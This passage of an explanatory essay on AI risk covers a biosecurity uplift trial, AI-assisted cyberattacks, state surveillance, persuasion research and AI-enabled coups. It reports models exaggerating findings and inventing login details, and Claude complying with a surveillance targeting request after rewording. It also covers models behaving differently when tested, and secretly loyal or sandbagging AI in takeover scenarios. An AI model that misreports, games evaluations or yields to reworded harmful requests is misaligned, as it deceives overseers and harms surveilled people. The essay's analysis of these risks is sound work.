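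After the trial, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI probably helped a bit, mainly by getting people started and moving them along. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to measure.

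The trial makes an effect as large as Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points look unlikely for mid-2025 models, but doesn't quite rule it out. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 17% with AI, a rise of almost eleven points. The comparison with Righetti's threshold is rough, since making influenza is a different and longer task than what the trial tested.

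The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

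The trial is decent evidence that AI had not yet made virus-building easy for beginners by August 2025, but it is weak evidence about anything later. Models have changed a great deal since that summer, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. Newer models make fewer of the errors that held people back in the DNA task, and users are getting better at asking for help. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

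### Why do models do so well on virology tests?

AI's results look far more alarming on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. It has 279 questions on how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and is designed to test practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of expert virologists. The beginners in the trial had access to o3, but it did not measurably help them complete the work.

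Part of the reason is what the test leaves out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, says the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The developer also used only the 107 questions that don't need images, although much of laboratory work is visual. A newer test covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their possible use in weapons, but it too measures knowledge of methods and troubleshooting.

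Hong and colleagues suggest another reason. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant, can't tell a good answer from a bad one and doesn't know what to ask next. A model could therefore answer an expert's questions very well and still be of little use to a beginner.

If that is right, AI might help trained people more than the trial suggests. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to seek help with biological threats from their models, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out details. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as an angry virology researcher, than about complete beginners. Sophisticated actors are much rarer but need less help. In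 the example at the start of this section, AI would raise the chance that each attempt succeeds but barely change the number of attempts.

Anthropic's safety thresholds follow a similar division. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against CB-1 misuse in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that they were needed. By February 2026 it was applying them to Claude Opus 4.6 because of capabilities the model had demonstrated. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

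Developers have an interest in how these judgements come out, though it's not obvious which outcome favours them. A finding of danger brings costly restrictions but also advertises a powerful product. More importantly, developers can't observe what they are trying to estimate. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how the help it measured in a test would carry over to the real world, partly because governments restrict information about who the attackers are and what they can do.

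### What do forecasters expect?

Because direct evidence is so thin, researchers have asked specialists for probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), one of the larger studies of this kind, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

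The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other twelve scenarios raised the risk by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. If those yearly risks held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and about 14% at the higher one.

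Most participants thought that AI wouldn't reach this level on the virology test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' real estimate is probably now below 1.5%. Someone who expected this result in the 2030s may have been picturing the much more capable AI of that decade, with all its other abilities, and would lower the estimate on learning that a model from 2025 could do it.

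A later survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts after o3 had done so well on the test, while the laboratory trial was under way or awaiting publication. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, though they were different people and the question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%.

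The same people predicted the results of the trial, and most expected too much from AI. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that if the trial were repeated, 7% would succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

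Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a much worse result, in which 25% of beginners with AI succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of the outbreak risk would then roughly double, to 0.7%, even though AI had made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if other obstacles remain, or if much of the existing risk comes from laboratory accidents and skilled people, which the survey's question also covered.

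In the earlier study, experts forecast a much lower risk if safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, and their median risk was 1.25% a year. The median fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that companies kept the leading models' parameters private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk that the experts attributed to AI. The forecast assumes that the measures work as intended, and only some of them involve changing AI.

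These studies also give only limited support to Karnofsky's argument, which relies on permanent harm to civilisation. Even the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central estimate would fall far short of that. AI could raise the risk of bad epidemics several times over while raising the risk of a permanent catastrophe by much less. But the risk of a permanent catastrophe could rise more than the risk of epidemics if AI helps people design worse pathogens than nature has produced.

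### What have criminals and spies done with AI?

There are many real cases of cyberattacks to study, but few of biological attacks. AI should also help cyberattackers sooner than other attackers, because they can test code easily and see at once whether it works.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude's reports also exaggerated its findings and sometimes included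 made-up login details, so the operators had to check them.

This case was important because AI did most of the work in a real attack. But Anthropic was the only source for these figures, and a state-backed team would have had skilled hackers anyway. The campaign is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that it lets beginners do expert work.

Cases involving less capable attackers are more relevant to small groups. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In February 2026 Amazon's security staff described a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, with limited technical skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. Amazon found no new or clever method. The attackers looked for weakly protected devices and moved on when they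 met a well-defended system. AI greatly increased the number of victims a mediocre attacker could reach, but seems to have helped much less with breaking into harder targets.

Controlled tests suggest the second limit may be weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives them hacking tasks graded by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten tries.

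The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can sometimes carry out a long series of steps by itself, but not how well it would do against a company that actively defends its network. The Amazon case suggests active defence makes a big difference. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, though many small organisations are slow to do so.

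None of this carries over easily to biology, where someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an attempt has failed and may not find out why.

### Would real attackers do better or worse than the tests suggest?

The volunteers in the laboratory trial had several advantages over a terrorist. They didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials or hide from the police, and the researchers had already divided the work into separate tasks. Their models also lacked the usual filters. An attacker using an ordinary commercial model has to get past its refusals and may attract the company's attention, although one running an altered open-weight model faces neither problem.

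But attackers also have advantages the volunteers lacked. They can take years instead of eight weeks, work in a team and recruit someone with the right training. The volunteers weren't allowed to research the tasks outside the sessions. They also had just one four-hour lesson in using AI, so a committed group would presumably learn to get more out of the models than most of the volunteers did.

Evaluations of biological risk mostly test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, and they hardly cover some other abilities. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that the operational side, such as planning and logistics, is less well understood. This was among the things Aum did badly, and AI agents are already fairly good at organising work. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that agents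 will soon also run specialised biology programs for users and explain the results in plain language. Most of these programs are freely available and have no safeguards, but they are currently hard for non-specialists to use.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently with real users, so a reassuring result is harder to trust. More trials would help with some of these problems. The most useful would probably repeat the laboratory study with current models and include people with some training, because specialists worry most about this group and the large trial tested only beginners.

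## Does AI make authoritarian governments stronger?

Most terrorists lack the skill to do what they want, whereas a dictator has trained staff, money and laboratories. His main weakness is that he depends on other people to listen to phone calls, delete posts, write newspaper articles, make arrests and, in a crisis, fire on crowds. Informers, censors, police and soldiers all cost money, and some sympathise with the people they are supposed to control.

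A dictator also finds it hard to learn what his subjects think. People who fear punishment praise him whatever they believe, and officials hide bad news because they could lose their jobs for reporting it. The more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about how many would turn on him given the chance, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma.

AI could loosen these limits in several ways:

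- Security services can intercept far more calls and messages than their analysts can read. A language model can read all of them, translate them and summarise what matters.
- Face recognition turns camera footage into a list of names, so police can find out who attended a protest without informers in the crowd.
- Simple censorship software looks for banned words, which people avoid with puns and nicknames. A language model can often work out what a post means.
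- A model can write a different piece of propaganda for each reader and answer the reader's objections.
- Programs can combine all these records to predict who will protest, or where.

By 2026 governments were doing most of this in some form. Prediction is probably the hardest part, because so few people organise protests. In a country of 10 million adults with 1,000 organisers, a program that flagged 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would list 900 organisers and almost 100,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a hundred people on the list would be organisers. A dictator worries less than a court would about the harmless people, but his police still can't follow 100,000 suspects. A language model might shorten the list to a size they could handle by reading the messages of everyone on it. The ability to read messages at scale may therefore matter more than prediction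 itself.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best early evidence on whether any of this works concerns face recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of Chinese records: news reports from 2014 to 2020 of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats; almost three million government purchasing contracts; and software registrations by 7,837 face-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 contracts with these firms.

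They first asked whether local governments buy the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter. Economic change might have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest takes place, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest that the weather helped to explain had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

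It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at calendar quarters when the weather favoured unrest, and tested whether the weather had less effect where police already had more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect by a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone didn't reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That is fairly direct evidence that AI can reduce a government's need for police.

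The finding on unrest is less certain than the finding on purchases. Its statistical significance is modest and depends somewhat on which local conditions the analysis controls for. Although the weather is close to random, police purchases are not, so a local government that buys AI may also be doing other things to prevent protest. The researchers tested some alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none explained the result. But fewer local protests don't show that AI has kept a regime in power that would otherwise have fallen. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

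They also found that the firms benefited. In the two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firm's chance of starting to export roughly tripled. So a government's spending on repression can help its AI industry, whose better products then help the government. The researchers call a lasting version of this cycle "AI-tocracy". They don't think it is inevitable, because autocrats also discourage inventors, for instance by seizing their companies.

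Exports could spread the benefits to governments that have no AI industry of their own. The researchers found 176 export deals by the Chinese firms, and the broader dataset they used on government purchases of AI surveillance covers 75 countries. A sale doesn't show that the buyer became more repressive, though, since governments also use such systems against ordinary crime.

### Language models in the security services

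These records end before language models were good enough to do an analyst's work. Much of the public evidence since then comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance by people connected with the governments of China, Iran and Mali.

The case from Mali may matter most for the spread of surveillance. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises a person's voice across SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and tries to infer secret meetings. An official can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model, without showing the court order that Malian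 law requires for some of the records. A poor government once needed a foreign supplier or a large team of engineers to build a system like this. If one person with a commercial AI model can now build one, export controls on surveillance equipment will do less to stop such systems from spreading.

In the Chinese cases, AI mostly saved labour. An intelligence unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A municipal police unit used Claude to collect online comments, query a government database and write daily reports. Someone whom Anthropic links to the police got Claude to name ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude at first refused to write that report, but complied after the user reworded the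 request. An operative who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

In Iran, a security organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. A related unit used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer timetable, that collected the identities of social media users.

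These cases are strong evidence that authoritarian governments find language models useful, but weaker evidence that the governments have become more powerful. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Some of the work was also small. One Chinese contractor's automated system processed between 15 and just over 30 news articles a day, which one person could easily read.

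But governments may watch more people when surveillance takes less work. A security service that needs a week of an analyst's time for each dossier will keep them only on people it already suspects, but if each takes a minute, it can keep one on every teacher and union member. Mali's system, which covers the whole mobile network, is closer to this than the Chinese and Iranian cases.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that repression still takes a lot of people. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", which CyberScoop reports revealed details of a worldwide campaign to harass and silence China's critics. OpenAI called the effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The model refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's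 prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several different models.

AI companies see only the activity they detect on their own systems. They can't see a government running an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the intelligence service ran the finished system with other models. Published cases therefore probably understate how much governments use AI. They also contain little evidence of results, because a company that sees a request for a list of targets usually can't see whether anyone made an arrest.

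### Does AI tell a dictator the truth?

AI could ease the dictator's dilemma by reading what people say in private. Private messages are probably a better guide to opinion than applause at a rally. But once people realise that someone is reading their messages, they may become as careful in private as they are in public.

The officials between the ruler and the AI also still want to please him. The Chinese users in Anthropic's report told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint", to describe the Tibetan administration in exile as illegal and to put quotation marks around phrases such as "human rights violations". One contractor had the model rate news items by political sensitivity and rewrite criticism in approved language before it went into a briefing for officials. AI has made such briefings faster to write, but not more honest. A leader who reads one learns what his critics have published,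 with a rebuttal already added.

Censoring a model causes a similar problem. If developers remove politically sensitive material from the training data, or train the model to avoid it, officials who rely on the model may get poor answers about the subjects most likely to bring down the government. A regime could keep an uncensored model for a few trusted people, but it would have to decide whom to trust, and everyone else in the government would still use the censored version.

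Even successful repression can deprive a ruler of information. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that some scholars think such reports help the central government learn what local officials are hiding. When workers protest over stolen wages, Beijing learns that something is wrong in their city. If face recognition deters the protest, the workers are still unpaid, but Beijing may not find out until the problem is much larger.

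### How persuasive is AI propaganda?

A ruler needs police less when his subjects agree with him. The strongest evidence on whether AI could persuade them comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 online conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which it was. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift towards the position,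 compared with the shift after a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to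 tell which claims were false. This helps propagandists, who can make a great many claims if the claims don't have to be true.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times the 7 pence that professional canvassers achieved.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

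It's doubtful that a state could get the 13-point effect from its propaganda. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, on policy questions where they had little reason to suspect a motive. People living under a dictatorship have good reason to distrust praise of the government, and many would ignore it. Anthropic's cases suggest that finding an audience is often harder than producing the content. Staff producing content for Russian state media used Claude to do the work of an editorial team, but one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views. As far as Anthropic could tell, a Kenyan campaign of mass-produced tweets didn't reach any real people outside its own network.

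Unlike the researchers, a government can repeat its message for years, silence people who would rebut it, and perhaps require every popular chatbot to take its side. The last method seems the most worrying, because people would start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or whether people would get used to them.

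Persuasion may also be less important to a dictator than to a politician who needs votes. Many people who dislike a regime stay quiet because they think nobody would join them. Propaganda can keep them quiet without changing their opinion of the regime, if it makes them believe that everyone else supports it. A thousand fake accounts might do that better than one excellent argument, though the experiments didn't test this.

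### When a democratic government wants the same tools

Democratic governments also want AI for surveillance and war, and in 2026 this led to a public dispute in the United States. Anthropic would let the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) use Claude for any lawful purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* (Bellan, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that a supplier's rules shouldn't limit the department. He gave the company a deadline, and according to TechRadar he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

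On 27 February Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that months of negotiation had broken down over the two exceptions. The president announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and news of a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI came at about the same time. The next week Anthropic confirmed it had received a formal letter and said it would go to court, according to The Verge's *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*.

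Hegseth's position has some force. In a democracy, elected legislatures and courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and few people would want a software company to have a veto over national defence. Anthropic partly agreed, saying that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. Many surveillance laws date from a time when no agency had enough staff to read everything it could collect. That shortage protected people, and AI removes it without any change in the law. A would-be autocrat could also change the law, or appoint officials who would interpret it loosely.

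The company's exceptions offer some extra protection against this, but not much if the government can turn to another supplier. The consultant's client in Mali did so easily. A rule that binds all developers would be harder to get around, but it would have to come from the same government it was meant to restrain.

### Would these governments have survived without AI?

The Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years without AI, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s. These regimes show that a government willing to pay for informers and censors can keep control through fear and censorship. For a regime that is already secure, AI may mostly save money. It could make more difference to a weak government such as Mali's, which could never have afforded enough analysts to watch the whole country.

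It's also hard to tell what AI has caused. Rich, well-organised governments are better at both buying technology and staying in power, and governments that expect trouble buy more of it. Either pattern could distort a comparison of how long autocracies with more and less AI last. The Chinese study handles this problem better than a comparison of countries could, but it measures only local unrest in one country with an older kind of AI. The developers' reports have no comparison group.

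The opponents of a regime can use AI too. An exile newspaper could use AI translation, as the operative in Syria did, to publish in ten languages, and journalists could use AI to search leaked files that they would never have time to read. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier technologies, including social media and better communications, helped protest movements. The uses that developers have caught are less benign. Anthropic found that people linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then used it to impersonate him and hold political conversations with his contacts.

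A government can do more with the same AI model than its critics can. It can connect the model to phone networks, street cameras and identity records, and arrest the people the model finds. Dissidents have mostly public information and no police. AI can help them expose a regime or spread news, but that weakens the regime only if enough people are willing to act on what they learn.

Surveillance of the public also does little to protect a ruler from his own side. Dictators often lose power to generals and ministers, and a mass protest is most dangerous to them when soldiers refuse to fire. Phone records and voice recognition would help a ruler watch his officers as well as his citizens, which might make plots harder to organise. He would still need enough officers to obey him, unless machines could do their work.

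## Could AI let a few people seize power, even in a democracy?

Very few people can carry out a coup if many others stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The plotters won because the rest of the army didn't stop them. In such cases, some soldiers fear bloodshed, some think the plotters have already won, and some can't tell what is happening until it is too late.

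More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where most soldiers accept civilian rule and expect their colleagues to accept it too. Civilian officials can also refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official obeyed, but the resignations helped cause an outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

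Even plotters with terrible weapons need other people's cooperation. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several colleagues tried to take over a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. They sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. The warheads were useless to the plotters, who needed people to arrest politicians and run ministries.

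AI might be able to do both. Sufficiently advanced AI could let a ruler manage without followers, whereas a weapon makes his followers more dangerous and an engineered virus couldn't replace them either. This is a plausible way for AI to be worse than other powerful technologies, as premise 4 requires, even if AI is no better at killing people.

### What kind of AI would this take?

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that beats top human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They also assume it can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. AI was far from this when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. No army yet has robots that can do everything a soldier does.

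Expert forecasts don't settle when AI could do all human work. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar, reports that leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047 and, in the same survey, a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

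Davidson and colleagues think three things would raise the risk of a coup: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

### An army that obeys one person

The simplest route starts with a head of state who already commands the military. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, tension with a rival country is rising and the army buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state wants robots that follow his orders, which sounds reasonable, since soldiers have to follow them too. Because the developers are in a hurry, they train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling what happens when the two conflict. If he later loses an election and orders the robots to surround parliament, they may well obey.

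Military robots could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them. Leaders want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and a war or pandemic gives them an excuse to skip the checks. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and the people who operate them are responsible for keeping their use legal. If an army removes the operators, it also removes that check unless somebody builds a replacement.

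Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that a plot needs the active help of 50 officers, and that each of them is 95% likely to go along with it and keep quiet. The chance that all 50 do so is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose that the plotter has 50,000 drones running the same AI model. Copies of one model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so he faces something closer to a single decision. If the model is 95% likely to obey, he has about a 95% chance of getting the whole force. (Real officers influence each other, so the 8% is too low, but the contrast would survive a more careful calculation.)

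Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter needn't automate the whole army, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because a small force of robots might meet more resistance than a small force of soldiers. One reason units stay in barracks during a coup is that they don't want to shoot other soldiers, and they would probably be much less reluctant to shoot at machines.

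Loyal AI could also help a leader who has no robots. He could use it to replace civil servants who object to illegal instructions, or to speed up the surveillance and propaganda that already help rulers elsewhere. Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland have dismantled checks on their own power without AI. This kind of gradual takeover has far more precedent than a robot coup and needs much less new technology.

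### Could an AI serve a secret master?

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public while covertly serving someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely master is an executive at a leading AI company. His path to power might go like this:

1. He replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
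2. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No employee sees the order.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. Defence contractors use the company's AI to design drones and communications networks, and the loyalty passes into those too.
5. The army deploys them, and he tells them to take over.

By April 2025, experiments had shown only early signs that an AI could be made secretly loyal to someone. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work and would have been very hard to do secretly to a well-known model. It may already have been possible to plant a "trojan", which makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular rare input, but a trojan produces only a few behaviours chosen in advance. A secretly loyal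 AI would have to work out how to help its master in situations he had not foreseen, hide its loyalty during tests, and remain loyal when other people retrained it.

The first step now seems less far-fetched. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026 than *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. That reduces the number of people who read the code closely. But it is still far from replacing the people who decide what to build and check whether it works, any of whom might notice something odd or tell a journalist.

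Researchers are planting hidden goals in models and developing audits to find them. Auditors have an advantage because they need to catch a plotter only once, in any test by any customer over a period of years. But they could lose that advantage if one company gets far ahead, because nobody outside it would understand its models well enough to check them. Auditors might have to rely on the suspect company's own AI for help. A model loyal to the plotter could also deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities so that outsiders underestimate it.

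Of the three risk factors, secret loyalties have the least evidence. But if they prove feasible, they would be among the hardest to deal with, because an army could buy machine soldiers from a democratic government's approved supplier, test them thoroughly and still not discover that they were loyal to someone else.

### When only a few people have the best AI

A plotter could also try to seize power without controlling any AI in the army or government, but he would need much better AI than everyone else. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company automates its own research, pulls far ahead of its rivals and makes years of technological progress in months. It makes trillions of dollars and spends them on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build thousands of small armed drones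 and use them to attack military and political leaders.

Building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes thousands of people, and some of them talk. Robot factories would remove the need for those people, but the factories would still be visible, and they would need land, electricity, metals and chips, most of which other companies supply. A government worried about the company's power could cut off any of these before taking legal action. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider building a secret army from the start riskier and less plausible for an executive than building ordinary industry and converting it later.

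A small group might also seize power by hacking, which would require fewer factories. The group would need far better hacking AI than anyone else, and the army it targeted would need to have already automated much of its force. If most of the army's systems shared the same weaknesses, the group might disable some systems and take control of the rest.

A few people could come to control the best AI in several ways. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink, partly because the cost of staying at the frontier was rising about 2.5-fold a year. A government might also merge the projects into one for security. Within each project, AI could replace the researchers who currently need access to the strongest models. A company might reasonably keep its most dangerous systems away from the public and most employees, but the chief executive could insist on using them without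 monitoring, and a president could demand the same on grounds of national security.

### How many workers could one project run?

Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 a single AI project could control the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. They divide the computing power a company could probably afford by the computing power one AI worker would need. For the second number, they use estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ basic operations a second. They get between 1 million and 10 billion copies of the AI, which implies that the company could afford a total of about 10²³ operations a second.

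They then count each copy as almost five people, because an AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year and an average American worker works about 1,800.

The answer depends mostly on how efficient the AI is. The table keeps total computing power fixed and changes only how much each copy of the AI needs. The last row goes beyond the range of estimates for the brain, to an AI that needs 100 times as much computing power as the highest estimate.

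| Operations per second for each copy | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 50,000 |

About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. A project with 500 million AI workers would have far more researchers than the rest of the world. With 5 million, it would have a quarter as many as the rest of the world, but still more than any single field, such as weapons design. With 50,000, it would have fewer workers than the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak.

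Skill and speed could raise these figures. Davidson and colleagues cite a finding that exceptional performers, about one person in 700, can be 25 times as productive as typical ones. If every copy worked at that level, even the 50,000 would do the work of 1.25 million typical people. A project could also run fewer copies faster. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does a month of eight-hour workdays in 24 hours, which might matter more in a crisis than having ten times as many copies.

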